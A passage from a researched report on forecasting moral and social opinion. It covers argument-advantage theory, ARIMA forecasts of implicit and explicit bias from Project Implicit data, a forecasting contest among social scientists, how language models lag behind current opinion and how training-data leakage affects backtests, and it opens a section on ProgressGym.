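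A longer series is less favourable to the model. Raters also lean towards allowing abortion for women on low incomes, by 0.19. At the model's average rate, support for letting a poor woman have an abortion would have risen by about 23 points between 1972 and 2016, but it fell by five points.

The release also said that most Americans opposed dividing parental leave equally between mothers and fathers, but that a majority would support it within 15 years. That forecast period ends in 2037.

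### Whether the ratings already contain the trend

The raters judged the arguments after decades of change in opinion, and their judgments may reflect that change. If raters in 1975 thought of gay sex as harmful, they would have ticked harm arguments against it, and its argument advantage would have been smaller or negative. According to PsyPost, Thekla Morgenroth and colleagues found that people often use harm arguments strategically in debates about women's control over their bodies. If the winning side of a debate adopts the most widely accepted arguments, argument advantage partly reflects which side has been winning.

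Supporters of the theory can reply that people on both sides of an issue give nearly the same ratings, but both sides have lived through the same change in opinion, which could have influenced their ratings. Strimling and colleagues acknowledge in the global study that nobody has directly tested whether argument advantages are stable over time. They point out that opinion trends have been stable, as the theory predicts if argument advantages are stable. But the trends would look the same if the ratings had followed opinion. The 2021 test is better evidence because the ratings were made before the changes in opinion, and in that test they forecast the size of change no better than past trends did. Asking new raters to score the same questions every ten years would largely settle whether ratings follow opinion.

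A simpler rule, always predicting a liberal shift, might also do almost as well. The sociologist Michael Hout examined a wide range of GSS questions and found that opinion within birth cohorts moved in a liberal direction on 48% of them and in a conservative direction on 11%. The rule would have been right for about four in five of the questions that moved either way. Argument advantage is closely related to this rule, since its correlation with how strongly liberals favour a policy is 0.80 in the 2023 study. Strimling and colleagues did not include the rule among their baseline forecasts. Argument advantage is worth its extra complexity only if it predicts which liberal positions will gain fastest, or which conservative ones will gain at all. The forecasts for 2021 explained 13% of the variation in how much opinion changed, or 39% without the 14 excluded questions, though measurement error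 lowers both figures.

### Whether the theory can predict a reversal

In the theory, support for the advantaged position cannot fall as long as the argument advantage stays fixed, because every factor in the formula for the change in p is zero or positive. Support can stop rising, and a larger share of conservatives makes it rise more slowly. The recent fall in acceptance of gay relations must then have come from something outside the theory.

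Strimling and colleagues accept that events and statements by politicians can move opinion, but they expect these effects to be temporary, while arguments continue to shift opinion in the same direction. They therefore expect their forecasts to be more accurate over long periods than short ones. That is reasonable, but it means that a few years of inaccurate forecasts are only weak evidence against the theory. The forecasts for 2030 should be a firmer test. From the 2018 starting point, the model implies that about 78% of Americans surveyed in the GSS will accept gay sex in 2030. If the figure is still in the high 60s, a temporary event will be a poor explanation for the gap.

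A reversal is easier to explain if people's underlying concerns can change. *Everyday norms have become more permissive over time and vary across cultures* (2025) uses a related framework in which norms shift when people give more or less weight to individualizing concerns relative to binding ones, such as authority and purity. If those binding concerns regained weight, a liberal trend could reverse. A forecaster would still have to predict that change, and ratings of arguments do not help with this.

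### Outside the United States

In the global study, Strimling and colleagues compared argument advantage with changes in opinion on 33 issues in 94 societies. Scores from raters in the United States and Greece agreed almost perfectly. Across all the issues, the correlation between argument advantage and opinion change was 0.63, so argument advantage accounted for about 40% of the variation. The correlation was 0.87 for ten issues in the combined World and European Values Surveys and 0.54 for 15 issues in the International Social Survey Programme. As the theory predicts, opinion also moved faster towards the advantaged position in societies where people relied more on individualizing concerns.

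The researchers highlight one clear miss. Raters thought individualizing arguments strongly favoured giving legal immigrants the same rights as citizens, but public support for this fell. The researchers suggest that rising migration changed the situation people were judging, a change the theory does not account for. Another miss in their results bears on one of the named forecasts, the institute's 2022 prediction that support for hitting children would soon become marginal in the United States and elsewhere. Individualizing arguments oppose hitting children, yet acceptance of parents beating their children rose on average across the 35 societies with data.

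The explanation for the overall pattern is also open to doubt. When Strimling and colleagues scored positions by how well they were supported by binding arguments, the correlation with change was −0.65, about as strong as the one for individualizing arguments. Opinion may be moving towards positions that people defend with fairness and liberty, or away from positions that depend on tradition and religion. Inglehart's theory of growing security could explain either. This matters for forecasting because a change that depends on security could stop or reverse in harder times even if the arguments stayed the same.

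In a policy brief, the Institute for Futures Studies says the method is not suited to opinion on economics or technology. The institute does recommend it for opinion on migration, although the method's clearest failure was on that subject.

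## Statistical forecasts of prejudice and a contest among social scientists

Strimling and colleagues forecast opinion from the arguments behind it. Economists often use a more general method that extends a series from its own past values, without a theory of what the series measures. The psychologists Tessa Charlesworth and Mahzarin Banaji used this method to estimate when several American prejudices would disappear. The Forecasting Collaborative, a large group of researchers, then tested whether social scientists could forecast more accurately than such methods.

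### Two measures of prejudice

Charlesworth and Banaji's data come from Project Implicit, a website where volunteers test their biases. For the explicit measure, people rate their preference between two groups, such as straight people and gay people, from −3 to +3. Zero means no preference, and positive numbers mean a preference for the group society favours, in this case straight people.

The implicit measure, the Implicit Association Test, times people as they sort words and pictures with two keys. Someone who sorts faster when "gay" shares a key with "bad" than with "good" gets a positive score. The score is the difference in average response time divided by the standard deviation of the response times, and it runs from −2 to 2.

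Implicit scores are unreliable for individuals. *Local Legislation is Associated With Regional Transgender Attitudes* cites a study in which people's scores on an implicit race test correlated at only 0.44 with their own scores two months later, compared with 0.88 for their self-reported preferences. The group's average hardly changed, however, and forecasting national trends requires only the average.

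Neither measure records moral opinion, since someone can feel more at ease with straight people and still find gay relationships morally acceptable. These series are therefore related to the Gallup and General Social Survey questions but can't substitute for them. Their advantage is their size, as Charlesworth and Banaji (2019), in *Patterns of Implicit and Explicit Attitudes*, analysed 4.4 million tests, enough for a separate average every month.

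Explicit bias fell on all six subjects studied, by amounts ranging from 15% for body weight to 49% for sexuality (Association for Psychological Science, *Implicit Attitudes Can Change Over the Long Term*). Implicit bias fell by 33% for sexuality, 17% for race and 15% for skin tone. It barely changed for age and disability, and it rose for body weight.

### How an ARIMA model makes a forecast

Charlesworth and Banaji used ARIMA (autoregressive integrated moving average) models. The forecaster first replaces the series with its month-to-month changes, a step called differencing. Average bias may fall for years, but the monthly changes vary around a fairly stable level, which makes them easier to model.

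The forecaster then estimates how each change depends on earlier changes and earlier forecast errors. A simple version is

change this month = c + φ × (last month's change) + θ × (last month's error) + new shock

The constant c gives the series a lasting slope, known as drift. The coefficient φ carries some of last month's movement into this month. A negative θ cancels part of any unexpected jump, on the assumption that the jump was partly noise.

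To look further ahead, the forecaster applies the equation again and again, treating each forecast change as if it had happened. Suppose c is −0.0005, φ is 0.5 and θ is −0.4. Last month bias fell by 0.003 but ended 0.002 higher than forecast:

- next month's change: −0.0005 + 0.5 × (−0.003) − 0.4 × 0.002 = −0.0028
- the month after, with the unknown error set to zero: −0.0005 + 0.5 × (−0.0028) = −0.0019

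Later changes settle at c ÷ (1 − φ), or −0.001 a month. Within a year the latest readings barely affect the slope, and the forecast is a straight line. If c were zero, the changes would shrink to nothing and the forecast would be flat. An elaborate ARIMA model therefore usually forecasts either the same slope as before or no change over the long run.

Each future month also adds an unpredictable shock, so the prediction interval widens over time. In the simplest case, where φ and θ are zero, its width grows with the square root of the time ahead, so it is four times as wide at sixteen months as at one. Charlesworth and Banaji's models also include seasonal terms, because bias tends to rise in winter. Their software selects each model's terms automatically, including any drift.

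### The first forecasts and an early success

In an essay summarising the results to 2016, Charlesworth and Banaji forecast that implicit bias about sexuality would reach zero between 2025 and 2045. They expected bias about age and disability to last more than 150 years, and bias about body weight was moving away from zero. They gave no dates for race or skin tone.

The forecasts did well at first. In 2022, Charlesworth and Banaji added tests taken up to 2020 and found that the trends had continued through Donald Trump's first election and the start of the pandemic. Implicit bias on race, skin tone, disability and weight rose around 2016, but only for about a year. In an interview, *Attitudes Improve for Sex and Race. Disability and Age?*, Charlesworth compared attitudes to a river that soon wears its way past a boulder.

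By then implicit bias on sexuality had fallen 64% in 14 years. Harvard Gazette's *Why disability bias is a particularly stubborn problem* (2022) reported that sexuality bias was already close to neutral, while disability bias had fallen only 3% and would take over 200 years to get there. Popular accounts were more optimistic. The Atlantic's *The Surprising Reason for the New Homophobia* recalled that anti-gay bias had been on track to reach zero soon, and the newsletter nabwmt, in *Stay Guarded Against Homophobia*, gave 2022 as the earliest date. At the pace of the central forecasts, explicit bias would have reached zero in late 2024 and implicit bias in about 2030, so the 2022 date probably came from the early end of a forecast interval.

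### What happened from 2021 to 2024

Charlesworth, Doyle and Banaji (2026), in *Patterns of Implicit and Explicit Attitudes V*, compared the forecasts with 2.5 million new responses. These are the trend levels after removing seasonal swings and noise:

| | Implicit, start of 2021 | Forecast, end of 2024 | Actual, end of 2024 | Explicit, start of 2021 | Forecast, end of 2024 | Actual, end of 2024 |
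|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexuality | 0.11 | 0.06 | 0.12 | 0.08 | −0.01 | 0.08 |
| Race | 0.23 | 0.21 | 0.25 | −0.04 | −0.12 | −0.01 |
| Skin tone | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.28 | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.09 |
| Age | 0.43 | 0.41 | 0.44 | 0.35 | 0.33 | 0.36 |
| Disability | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.52 | 0.30 | 0.29 | 0.32 |
| Body weight | 0.46 | 0.46 | 0.48 | 0.58 | 0.56 | 0.65 |

All twelve forecasts were too low. Their average error at the end of 2024 was 0.033 on the implicit scale and 0.07 on the explicit one. Assuming no change from the start of 2021 would have roughly halved these errors, to about 0.018 and 0.03, and would have been at least as accurate in every row. That baseline has a slight advantage because it uses the first reading of the new period, but one extra month of data cannot account for much of the difference.

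The prediction intervals held up much better. Charlesworth and colleagues write that most of the trends left the 80% intervals, but in their monthly figures, most months fall inside those intervals for eleven of the twelve series. The exception is implicit age bias, with 33% of months inside. Averaged over all twelve series, the 80% intervals contained 82% of the monthly results and the 95% intervals contained 97.5%. Results from neighbouring months are not independent, so this is weaker evidence of good calibration than it looks. Still, the forecasts had included the possibility of a stall or a small reversal, which people left out when they quoted a single date for the end of bias.

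### How large the rise in anti-gay bias was

In a New York Times essay, Charlesworth and the psychologist Eli Finkel wrote that acceptance of gay people had peaked around 2020 and "sharply reversed since then". A critic at UnHerd (2026) objected that homophobia researchers sometimes oversell their conclusions.

The critic has a point about the average. Explicit bias on sexuality rose by 10%, but it started so low that the rise was only about 0.01 points on the seven-point scale. It had fallen by more than 0.5 points since 2007. Charlesworth and colleagues report a 79% increase in explicit anti-Black bias, even though respondents started with a slight average preference for Black people and ended closer to neutral.

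Explicit anti-gay bias rose much more among conservatives than on average, however, from 0.82 to 1.11. Liberals went from −0.38 to −0.45, a growing preference for gay people. Nearly three liberals take the sexuality test for every conservative, so a shift among conservatives affects its average less than it would affect the country's. Gallup found a steep fall in Republican support for same-sex marriage, while PRRI found almost none. The test results fit Gallup's finding, although they come from volunteers and describe conservatives rather than Republicans.

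Bias rose most among younger respondents, who had previously been losing it fastest. Their explicit score on sexuality went from −0.17 to −0.01, while older respondents' scores rose by about 0.02. Charlesworth and colleagues weighted the monthly samples to keep the mix of age, sex, race, education and politics constant, and first-time test takers showed the same trends. A change in who took the test is therefore a less likely explanation, though weighting cannot correct for other factors that lead people to take a bias test.

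The researchers also looked for causes. If hostility to transgender people had spread to gay people, anti-transgender bias should have risen first, but they found no sign that it did. For part of the period, anti-gay bias seemed to rise first. Anti-gay bias also did not rise more in states where Trump did better in 2020. Searches for "sexual grooming", a phrase used in campaigns against gay and transgender people, rose in the same months as explicit bias but did not precede it. Charlesworth and colleagues suggest a combination of the pandemic, economic insecurity and political hostility, but acknowledge that they arrived at this explanation after seeing the results.

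In an exploratory analysis, implicit bias on most subjects reached a turning point in mid-2020, about a year before explicit bias did. If that order is real, implicit tests could give forecasters some warning of shifts in explicit bias. But on sexuality, implicit and explicit bias turned within a month of each other, so the implicit test gave no useful lead over asking people directly.

### New dates, and what neutral means

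With the new data included, the models give these dates for implicit bias:

| | Central forecast for neutrality | Favourable edge of 95% interval | Unfavourable edge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sexuality | 2039 | Neutral in 2029 | Neutral in 2076 |
| Race | Over 200 years away | Neutral in 2060 | Doubled by 2089 |
| Skin tone | Over 200 years away | Neutral in 2132 | Doubled by 2126 |
| Age | Over 200 years away | Over 200 years away | Doubled by 2172 |
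| Disability | Over 200 years away | Neutral in 2168 | Doubled by 2138 |
| Body weight | Over 200 years away | Neutral in 2061 | Doubled by 2041 |

Here, "over 200 years" mostly means that the central forecast is flat, not that progress is very slow. Among the implicit series, the software included drift only for sexuality. Explicit bias on sexuality has fallen 86% since 2007, to only 0.08, but its central date is still over 200 years away because its model has no drift. Implicit bias on sexuality fell less, yet its date is 2039 because its model includes drift. A forecaster who overrode the software's choice about drift could move a date by centuries.

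The 2019 forecast for sexuality has not failed, since 2039 is still within its range of 2025 to 2045. Whether bias has reached neutral depends on how neutral is defined. Morehouse and Banaji (2024), in *The Science of Implicit Race Bias*, count individual scores within 0.15 of zero as little or no bias. If that rule were applied to averages, sexuality bias would have met it by 2021 and would still meet it. An average near zero can also hide disagreement. The average implicit bias of 0.12 at the end of 2024 combines averages of 0.39 among conservatives and −0.04 among liberals.

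Forecasts are also less reliable when the data arrive late. In April 2025, the University of Illinois' *Study finds global downturn in bias against stigmatized groups* described American bias as falling since 2007. The study's data came from before 2020, as Charlesworth and colleagues note, and so could not show the later stall.

### A contest among social scientists

Charlesworth and Banaji tested one family of models. The Forecasting Collaborative (2023), in *Insights into the accuracy of social scientists' forecasts of societal change*, compared many methods on the same data. In spring 2020 it gave 86 teams of researchers 39 months of American figures and asked for monthly forecasts from May 2020 to April 2021. Teams chose from twelve series:

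- explicit and implicit bias against Black Americans and against Asian Americans
- explicit and implicit association of men with careers and women with family
- support for Democrats, support for Republicans, and the gap in approval between their voters
- life satisfaction, positive feeling and negative feeling, estimated from posts on Twitter

Halfway through, the organisers released six more months of data and held a second contest, with 120 teams, to forecast the remaining six months. The bias series came from Project Implicit.

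The organisers compared the teams with three baselines: the average of past values, a random walk (roughly "no change" plus random steps), and a straight line fitted to past data. The teams' forecasts beat all three on only one series in the first contest, explicit gender bias, and on five in the second, all about racial or gender bias. Beating all three is a demanding test because a forecaster cannot know in advance which baseline will do best. The teams beat the average of the three baselines on three series in the first contest and seven in the second.

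The organisers also showed the data to 802 members of the public. Overall, the scientists' forecasts were not significantly more accurate than the public's. The scientists did better on life satisfaction, political polarisation and the two measures of gender bias, but the evidence was strong only for life satisfaction.

Errors varied a lot by subject. For explicit gender bias, the teams' average error was about the same as the error from predicting no change one month ahead in the earlier data. For implicit bias against Black Americans, it was nearly six times as large. Teams expected more bias than there was, perhaps because the protests after George Floyd's murder in May 2020 reduced it. Later Project Implicit data show that implicit racial bias began to rise again around the middle of that year, so a model fitted to the drop could easily have wrongly predicted that it would continue.

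### Habits that went with smaller errors

About two-fifths of the forecasts were based only on theory or intuition, and these were less accurate than forecasts that used past data. In the first contest, they were no better than the public's. Simpler statistical models were more accurate than complex ones. Teams also did better if members had published on the subject, had entered forecasting contests before or came from several disciplines.

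More confident teams were not more accurate, and neither were teams that built the course of the pandemic into their forecasts. All the measured features of teams and methods together explained only about 4% of the variation in accuracy, leaving aside differences between subjects. The teams had also chosen their own methods, so good forecasters may have preferred simple models.

More recent data improved accuracy more clearly. Among teams that entered both contests, forecasts for November 2020 to April 2021 had an average scaled error of 2.54 when made in spring and 1.99 when made in autumn. But teams that revised an old forecast were no more accurate than newcomers with the same data.

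Igor Grossmann, who led the Collaborative, also ran four studies comparing predictions by psychologists and lay people with later events. PsyPost (2023) reported that this work, too, raised doubts about psychologists' accuracy. Expertise seems to help more in predicting experimental results. In *Can large language models help predict results*, a study of forecasts of a behavioural experiment, researchers' predictions correlated at 0.61 with the results, compared with 0.38 for people recruited at the University of Auckland. Experiments hold constant most of the outside influences that affect a national trend. The study did not test the Collaborative's series or methods, so it does not show whether social scientists would do better in a calmer year.

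### Why the horizon changes which method wins

Over a year, a forecast of no change is hard to beat because most attitudes move less than polls vary by chance. Two polls with Gallup's margin of error typically differ by about 2.8 points even if opinion hasn't changed.

The typical error of a "no change" forecast, like that of a trend line whose slope is wrong by half a point a year, combines polling noise with the accumulated error in slope. After 20 years, the trend line's typical error is √(2.8² + 10²), or 10.4 points.

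| True drift | Method | Typical error after 1 year | Typical error after 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point a year | No change | 3.0 | 20.2 |
| 1 point a year | Trend line | 2.9 | 10.4 |
| 0.24 points a year | No change | 2.8 | 5.6 |
| 0.24 points a year | Trend line | 2.9 | 10.4 |

After one year, nobody could tell from a few polls which method was more accurate. After twenty, the trend line is far more accurate than a forecast of no change for the fast-moving issue and far less accurate for the slow one, whose drift is the median for General Social Survey questions. A longer horizon makes the difference between the methods easier to see, but does not by itself favour the trend line. If opinion moves by μ points a year and the trend line rises by m, then after h years "no change" is off by μ × h and the trend line by (m − μ) × h, apart from noise. The trend line is closer only if m has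 the same sign as μ and is less than twice as large.

Results on real questions are consistent with this. In the backtests by Strimling and colleagues, forecasts based on past trends beat "no change" by 0.4 points over two years and 1.4 points over eight. Implicit bias on sexuality shows how much the starting date matters. It was roughly 0.21 in 2016. A straight line from there to zero in 2035, the middle of Charlesworth and Banaji's range, gives about 0.12 at the end of 2024, which matches the measured level. A "no change" forecast from 2016 would have missed by 0.09. From 2021, "no change" was the better forecast, because bias had fallen faster than that line until 2020 and then stopped falling.

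A twelve-month contest therefore cannot show whether theories of value change are useful over decades. A theory could correctly predict a drift of one point a year and still improve on the baseline by less than a fifth of a point. The Collaborative's year was also unusual because several series jumped at the start of the pandemic and then moved back towards their old levels. As a result, teams' errors were larger in the first six months than in the last six, whereas errors normally grow as forecasts reach further ahead. Of the series in the contest, only those on bias come close to measuring moral opinion.

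A contest to forecast opinion twenty years ahead would take twenty years to score. Researchers can instead ask for forecasts from old data, but the Collaborative points out that forecasters would already know what happened afterward. Researchers could also register long-range forecasts now and publish scores every year, as long as nobody drew conclusions from the first few years' results, which would mostly reflect noise.

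## Language models trained on opinion at one date

A language model learns about public opinion from text and human judgments that its developers gathered up to some date. After training, its estimate of public opinion stays fixed unless the developers train it again or someone gives it newer text, whereas a pollster can replace an outdated estimate by running another poll.

### Three dates in one model

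The first date is the training cutoff, when the pre-training text ends. *LLMLagBench* (2025) estimates cutoffs by testing models on events from successive periods. Answers from xAI's Grok-4 stayed accurate for events up to late 2024, which matches the company's stated cutoff of November 2024. The benchmark dates the model's release to August 2025, so its newest text was already nine months old at release and would be 21 months old a year later. When the researchers asked Grok-4 for its cutoff, it answered November 2023.

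Much of the training text is older than the cutoff, because web crawls also collect pages written years earlier. In *Dated Data*, Cheng, Marone and colleagues (2024) estimated an "effective cutoff" for separate parts of the training data and found that it often differs sharply from the date developers report.

Preference training adds opinions from a second date. It follows pre-training, so the raters' judgments can be more recent than the text. Developers rarely publish these judgments, so their age is hard to establish. A reasonable guess is a few months to a few years, since a company can collect new ratings for each model or reuse old ones.

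The third date is that of the written principles that some companies use to train their models. A company can revise its principles in a day, but the ideas in them may be much older. Anthropic's 2023 principles for its Claude models drew partly on the Universal Declaration of Human Rights of 1948, which gives "men and women of full age" the right to marry. Few readers in 1948 would have taken that to cover marriage between two men, but many would today. How a model applies an old principle therefore also depends on the newer text and ratings used to train it.

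### Whose opinions the models reproduce

In *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023) asked nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs 1,498 multiple-choice questions from Pew surveys of Americans. They compared the probability each model assigned to each option with the share of respondents who chose it.

Their score accounts for the order of the options, and a perfect match scores 1. Suppose 40%, 30%, 20% and 10% of people choose the four options from "a great deal" to "not at all", while a model assigns them 10%, 20%, 30% and 40%. The running totals after each of the first three options are 40, 70 and 90 for people and 10, 30 and 60 for the model. The gaps add up to 100 points out of a possible 300, so the score is 1 − 100/300, or 0.67.

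OpenAI's davinci, which had only pre-training, scored 0.774 for similarity to liberals' opinions and 0.773 for similarity to conservatives'. The later text-davinci-003, which OpenAI had tuned with human feedback, scored 0.721 and 0.683, a larger drop for conservatives. The scores fell partly because the tuned model usually put nearly all its probability on one option. For example, it gave Joe Biden an approval rating above 99%, which few groups of real people would do.

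The tuned OpenAI models' opinions were closest to those of liberal, educated and well-off Americans. These groups resemble the raters OpenAI had described in an earlier paper, who were mostly young and college-educated, with almost nobody over 65. Santurkar and colleagues caution that the raters for the released models may have been different people.

Young raters could also make a model's answers resemble those of a later public, if cohort replacement continued in the same direction. In PRRI's 2015 survey, support for same-sex marriage was 18 points higher among adults under 30 than among all adults. By 2025 the difference was two points, so young raters would no longer make a model's answers on this question much more supportive than the public's.

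*Large Language Model Psychometrics* (2025), a review of later work, reports a persistent mismatch between models' answers and public opinion, and cites several studies that found a left-libertarian lean in tuned models. It also cites evidence that some models favour options because of their position in the list, and that their political answers can become statistically random once this bias is corrected. Santurkar and colleagues had checked their results by reordering the options.

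### Opinions of which year

In *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion*, Liu, Kaneko and Chu (2025) compared language models' answers to 75 questions with people's answers in three rounds of the World Values Survey. Answers from GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 were closest to the latest round, at least in countries whose opinions the models matched well. Liu and colleagues suggest that present-day raters and the growth of online text both contribute to this, but they tested neither explanation. The American interviews in the latest round date from 2017, eight years before OpenAI released GPT-5.

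In two studies from 2026, models had to estimate a country's answers rather than give their own. A model could correctly estimate that two-thirds of Americans support same-sex marriage and still defend it every time a user asks for advice, rather than two-thirds of the time.

Daryani, Bogen and Daepp (2026), in *Accurate in space, unreliable in time*, placed 40 countries on a map of values that Inglehart helped to devise. When the question named a country but no year, all four models put countries fairly close to their latest surveyed position. The researchers then looked for the survey year that each estimate matched best, in the 36 countries whose values had measurably moved:

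| Model | Countries where the latest survey matched best | Average years behind the latest survey |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 36% | 7.0 |
| GPT-5.5 | 42% | 6.0 |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | about 57% | 4.7 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | about 57% | 4.5 |

These lags are probably overestimated. An estimate can match the latest survey or an earlier one but never a later one, so random errors can only lengthen the lag. When the researchers averaged the distances over all the countries, the latest survey fitted best for every model. Three of the models placed countries too far towards tolerance, gender equality and similar values. Most countries had been moving that way, so the estimates seem to be ahead of the surveys on this dimension.

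*ChronoCulture* (Saha, Khurana and colleagues, 2026) tested language models against 10,360 pairs of surveys, each pair covering the same question in the same country at two dates. When no year was stated, the models' estimates were closest to the newest survey in only 46% to 48% of cases. Naming the year improved between 20% and 44% of estimates, depending on the model, but worsened a similar share. Where opinion had changed, a model's estimates for the two dates were usually both closer to the same one of the two surveys. For instance, Canadian attitudes to abortion shifted markedly between 1999 and 2022, but Llama-3.3-70B gave nearly the same estimate for both years.

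Both studies found that models capture the direction of change better than its size. In the ten countries that had moved steadily in one direction, the typical estimate in Daryani and colleagues' study covered 45% to 68% of the distance they had moved, depending on the model. For large shifts, the models in *ChronoCulture* got the direction right in 82% to 94% of cases on family and life priorities, but only about half the time on democracy and social inequality.

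### Filling in missing survey years

Researchers can also train a model directly on survey answers. In *AI-Augmented Surveys*, Kim and Lee (2023) used General Social Survey answers from 68,846 people to 3,699 questions between 1972 and 2021, with the answers to each question reduced to two options. A small language model, Alpaca-7B, converts each question's wording into a list of numbers. Kim and Lee left Alpaca-7B unchanged and trained a second network that combines these numbers with others representing the respondent and the survey year, then estimates the probability that the respondent would agree. Kim and Lee then estimated national opinion by taking a weighted average over respondents.

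Kim and Lee tested the model by hiding all the answers to a question in some years and, in a separate test, hiding some questions entirely. For missing years, 74% of the national estimates were within five points of the true figure. For questions the model had never seen, only 18% were within five points and 34% within ten. The method is therefore useful for filling gaps in an existing series but poor for estimating opinion on new moral questions.

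Kim and Lee also compared their model with trend lines fitted separately to each question. These are the average errors in percentage points:

| Missing years tested | Kim and Lee's model | Best trend line |
|---|---|---|
| All | 3.8 | 3.0 |
| Question asked in only one other year | 5.1 | – |
| Question asked in two other years | 4.7 | 5.5 |
| Three or more years from the nearest survey | 4.7 | 5.4 |
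| Questions with volatile opinion | 4.5 | 4.4 |

The first row makes the trend lines look slightly better than they are, because a trend line needs at least two readings and the hardest questions have fewer. Even so, where a question has a long series, a simple curve does about as well as the language model. The model is most useful where data are sparse.

The main example was same-sex marriage. One version of the survey's marriage question appears only from 2006 to 2018, and the model estimated support back to 1972. Its estimates followed the gradual rise in support in 16 polls by other organisations between 1992 and 2015, but none of those polls covers the first twenty years of the estimates. The survey also included a nearly identical question in 1988, so the training data may have contained an early measurement of the same opinion.

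Some of the hidden years came after every other year in which the survey had asked the question. Kim and Lee call predicting these years forecasting, and the average error was 4.9 points. But the training data still included the same people's answers to other questions in the hidden year, whereas someone forecasting 2018 opinion in 2010 would have no interviews from 2018. The result shows how well people's other opinions predict a missing one, which is easier than predicting how a future public will answer.

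### Predicting a later survey

Predicting a later survey round is harder when all of its answers are withheld. In *Matching-LLM*, Jiang, Wei and Zhang (2024) described each American and Chinese respondent in the latest World Values Survey to GPT-4o and asked it for that person's answers. As a no-change forecast, they used the answers of a similar person in the previous round. They also tried a weighted mix of the two, which they tested on six questions about gender and family that they had not used to set the weights. The mix beat GPT-4o alone in 11 of 12 comparisons, but in China the no-change forecast beat the mix on all six questions.

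The same researchers simulated the 2024 American presidential election before the vote. Their mix of GPT-4o's predictions and past results gave the Republicans 310 electoral votes, close to the actual 312. GPT-4o alone gave them 319, and past results alone gave them 291. The mix's accuracy is impressive, but this was one election, and the researchers had not registered the method in advance. They gave past results a weight of 0.82, the low end of a range whose best estimate was 0.90.

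Pi, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Static Snapshots*, tuned models on earlier survey rounds, gave them news events from the intervening years, and had them predict the most common answer in each of 51 Chinese and American groups in 2017 and 2018. They report gains of up to 31% over models without this tuning on questions used in training, and up to 34% on new ones. Repeating the previous round's most common answer is a more demanding baseline, because Saha and colleagues found that this answer stayed the same in 68% of the cases where opinion had shifted. *Language Model Fine-Tuning on Scaled Survey Data* (2025) also reports better predictions for survey rounds left out of training.

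None of these studies shows a model forecasting a change of direction before it happened. The closest evidence comes from Daryani and colleagues, who identified six countries whose values had turned back, including Japan, India and Indonesia, and asked four models about the years before and after. The models produced a sharp turn at the right time in seven of 24 attempts, and only four of those turns were at least half as large as the real one. The models also had the advantage of hindsight, because their training data included text from after the reversals. The survey data end too early to test whether models reproduce the recent fall in American support for same-sex marriage.

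### Leakage

Most of these tests are easier than forecasting because the model's training text is newer than the survey. GPT-4o's training text, for example, is several years newer than the survey answers that Jiang and colleagues used it to predict. If a model's training text includes the outcome, a correct answer may be recall rather than prediction, a problem researchers call leakage.

*Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* (2026) defines leakage using two dates, the as-of date (the last day whose information a real forecaster could have used) and the model's training cutoff. An outcome can leak if it became known after the as-of date but by the training cutoff. Suppose someone asks a model trained on text up to 2024 to forecast, as if it were 2021, Gallup's next reading on same-sex marriage. The training text probably includes the 71% support that Gallup found in 2022, along with articles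 discussing it.

Telling the model to ignore later information does not reliably work. According to *All Leaks Count, Some Count More* (2026), models cannot consistently identify which parts of their knowledge are too recent. Search tools add to the risk, because date filters can let later pages through.

The clearest measurements of leakage come from finance. *DatedGPT* (2026) compared models with and without access to later text and found that access produced a statistically significant gain in apparent forecasting performance. In *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts* (2025), the part of a model's forecasting signal that came from memorised outcomes disappeared after the training cutoff, but another part remained. Leakage can therefore make a model's real forecasting ability look greater than it is, as well as make a model with no such ability appear to have it.

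Some opinion researchers have begun to check whether models are recalling survey answers from their training text. Kim and Lee point out that their model, whose pre-training text predates 2021, did about as well on that year as on earlier ones. *What Is a Simulated Respondent Worth?* (2026) tested sixteen models on 961 questions from older surveys, then repeated the analysis on two later polls that the researchers had set aside until their method was final. *A Framework for Using and Evaluating LLMs as Surrogate Experts* (2026) compared models with yearly surveys of computer-security staff. The models matched the surveys poorly both before and after their training cutoffs, so they showed no sign of having memorised the answers or of following how the answers changed.

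### How to run a fair test

To test a model's forecasts of moral opinion fairly, researchers should first find its real training cutoff by testing it on dated events. The survey interviews, not just the publication of their results, must come after that cutoff with some margin, because people write about changes in opinion as they happen. The cutoff should also take preference ratings into account, since a model trained on text up to 2024 and ratings from 2025 has some information about opinion in 2025. Researchers should then switch off web search, register the model's forecasts before the survey results come out, and compare them with a forecast of no change and one that extends the past trend.

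As in any contest over long-range forecasts, the main difficulty in testing a newly released model is the wait for outcomes. There may be only a year or so of opinion data from after its training cutoff to score its forecasts against.

Forecasts from models trained only on old text can be checked without waiting. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026), which presents models trained on Polish text from before 1918, lists several other families of such models. TiMaGPT has twelve models with cutoffs between 2011 and 2022, and ChronoGPT has one for each year from 1999 to 2024. A model with a 2004 cutoff could forecast support for same-sex marriage in 2015, and one with a 2021 cutoff could forecast Gallup's 2026 figure. The second forecast would test whether text available by 2021 showed any sign of the later fall in support.

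Older cutoffs are possible but harder to use. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) describes TypewriterLM, trained on 54 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of text dating up to that year. Its developers cleaned the collection to remove later material. They also took every example answer from documents of the period, because answers written by a modern model could bring in modern knowledge. ProgressGym trains models on text from successive centuries to study moral change.

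Forecasts from a model with a 1913 cutoff cannot be checked against opinion polls for the first two decades, because the main American poll archive begins in 1935. The model's training text also comes from people who could get published, whose morals may have differed from the public's. Polls are available for checking the models with cutoffs since 1999, but most of these models are small. If one failed to forecast a change in opinion, the cause could be its limited ability rather than a lack of warning signs in the text.

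## ProgressGym: training a model on extrapolated values

In *ProgressGym*, Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) extended the trend in moral answers given by models of past centuries, then trained an AI model to hold the values that the trend predicted. This early experiment is apparently still the only one in which anyone has trained an AI model on projected values.

The ProgressGym researchers worried that a chatbot trained on present opinion would pass present moral mistakes back to its users and make those mistakes harder to correct. They hoped that a model trained on anticipated values would do this less. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (2025) examines the risk further.

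### Stand-ins for nine centuries

The training text runs from 1221 to 2022 and is 99.94% English. The shares below follow from the published document counts and average lengths:

| Source | Years covered | Documents | Share of text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project Gutenberg (out-of-copyright books) | 1221–2011 | 3,130 | 2.5% |
| Early English Books Online | 1473–1865 | 60,221 | 18.0% |
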